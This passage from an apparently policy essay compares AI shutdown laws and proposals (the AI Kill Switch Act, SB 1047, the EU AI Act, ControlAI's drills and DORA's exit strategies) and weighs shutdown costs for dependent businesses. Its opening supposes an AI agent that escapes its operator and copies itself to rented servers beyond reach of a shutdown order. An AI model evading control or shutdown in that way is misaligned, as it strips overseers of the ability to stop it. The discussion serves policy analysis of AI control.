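The objection that AI has no single plug is a good argument against laws that assume one. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a forger who misuses a commercial model is fairly easy to block, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require organisations to coordinate several broad measures. The AI Kill Switch Act is better suited to stopping the forger because its orders go to the company that offers the model. That company might have no way to reach an agent that had copied itself to rented servers elsewhere. SB 1047 was more useful against escaped agents because it also put a duty on large cloud companies.

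Open-weight models make the problem worse, because anyone who downloads the published weights can keep running the model whatever the developer or a government later decides. SB 1047 limited a full shutdown to what the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so a developer that only published weights would probably fall outside it. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model could be covered, but an order to that company wouldn't stop a copy on somebody's own server. The European Commission could have a published model withdrawn from sale, but copies already downloaded could still be run.

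A kill-switch law may push criminals towards models that nobody can switch off. It would still be useful where the open models are less capable, or where a task needs more chips than most criminals can get. The largest models run on expensive equipment, usually in data centres, so the data centre's owner can often stop a copy when the developer can't.

When people want an off switch for the ordinary reasons, open weights are a smaller problem and sometimes an advantage, because users control their own copies. But publishing weights is an irreversible choice of the kind Arrow and Fisher analysed. As a compromise, a developer could offer a new model as a hosted service for six months, see what goes wrong, and only then decide whether to publish. Researchers and small firms would have to wait, and developers facing competition might find six months very long.

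### What happens to the people who relied on the system

A shutdown order also affects customers who have done nothing wrong, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep going. The loss could exceed the damage that prompted the order. Suppose that 10,000 businesses rely on a model and that each loses $50,000 a day without it:

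10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary act once a system has done $100 million of damage. A complete shutdown would cost these businesses that much in less than five hours. The shutdown could still be right if the system was about to do far more harm, but the secretary would need to know both how much harm it would prevent and how much it would cost. If fallbacks reduced the loss to $5,000 per business, the shutdown would cost $50 million a day and take two days to reach $100 million, so officials could justify acting on weaker evidence.

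None of the American texts does much to bring about the second situation. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk that a measure will disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider requiring that work that depends on the model be moved to a backup system or an earlier version. Both are sensible, but the duty is weak because the secretary could consider them and still require nothing. A developer can keep an earlier model ready, as Anthropic could when it shut down Fable 5, but it can't keep a hospital's nurses in practice at doing the work themselves.

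The EU AI Act deals with dependence only indirectly. It requires that a system can be halted in a safe state, and suppliers may use backup plans to make the system robust. The people who oversee it must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a computer too readily. But an organisation can comply with Article 14 and still have nobody who can do the work once the system is stopped.

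*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the British campaign group ControlAI, is the most explicit about testing. It calls for governments to hold kill switches and test them by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. ControlAI compares these tests to the test messages that keep the emergency line between Washington and Moscow working.

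Ten minutes a year is less downtime than many online services already have. Stopping every supplier at once would also prevent customers from switching to a rival, so the drill would at least show which automatic systems depend on AI of any kind. But a five-minute stop wouldn't show whether a bank could process loans by hand for a week. The drills also wouldn't provide much evidence that the switch is reliable, because at two a year it would take 150 years to produce the 300 clean stops in the earlier calculation. Companies could test smaller switches far more often, and hospitals could hold longer exercises one department at a time.

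The best legal model for dealing with dependence is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which isn't specific to AI and has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm that buys a digital service for a critical or important function to have an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming service to its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

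The contract for such a function must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves. Before signing, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already buys too much from it. The firm must also test its wider continuity plans at least once a year.

A bank that used Claude to detect fraud would therefore need to have prepared much of what the Pentagon had to improvise in 2026. It would know which processes used the model, have a replacement in mind and have rehearsed at least part of the move. This preparation costs money, and the bank may never use the plan, but it would lower D, the cost of stopping, whether the reason was a defect, a price rise or a US government order.

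DORA also addresses the harm that officials can do by ordering a stop. Supervisors can make firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service as a last resort, but they must first take into account whether the suspension would endanger the firms' ability to keep operating. None of the American proposals requires officials to consider individual customers in this way, although the secretary or a state official who acted proportionately might do so anyway.

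Extending DORA's approach to hospitals or power companies would be reasonable, but a hospital would need more than an exit plan. DORA deals with leaving a supplier, and a firm can usually comply by arranging another one, which leaves it just as dependent on that kind of tool. The transition period also wouldn't help if a government banned the service overnight. A supervisor could check that people can still do the work by asking a firm to run one critical process without AI for a day, with its usual staff on a normal workday.
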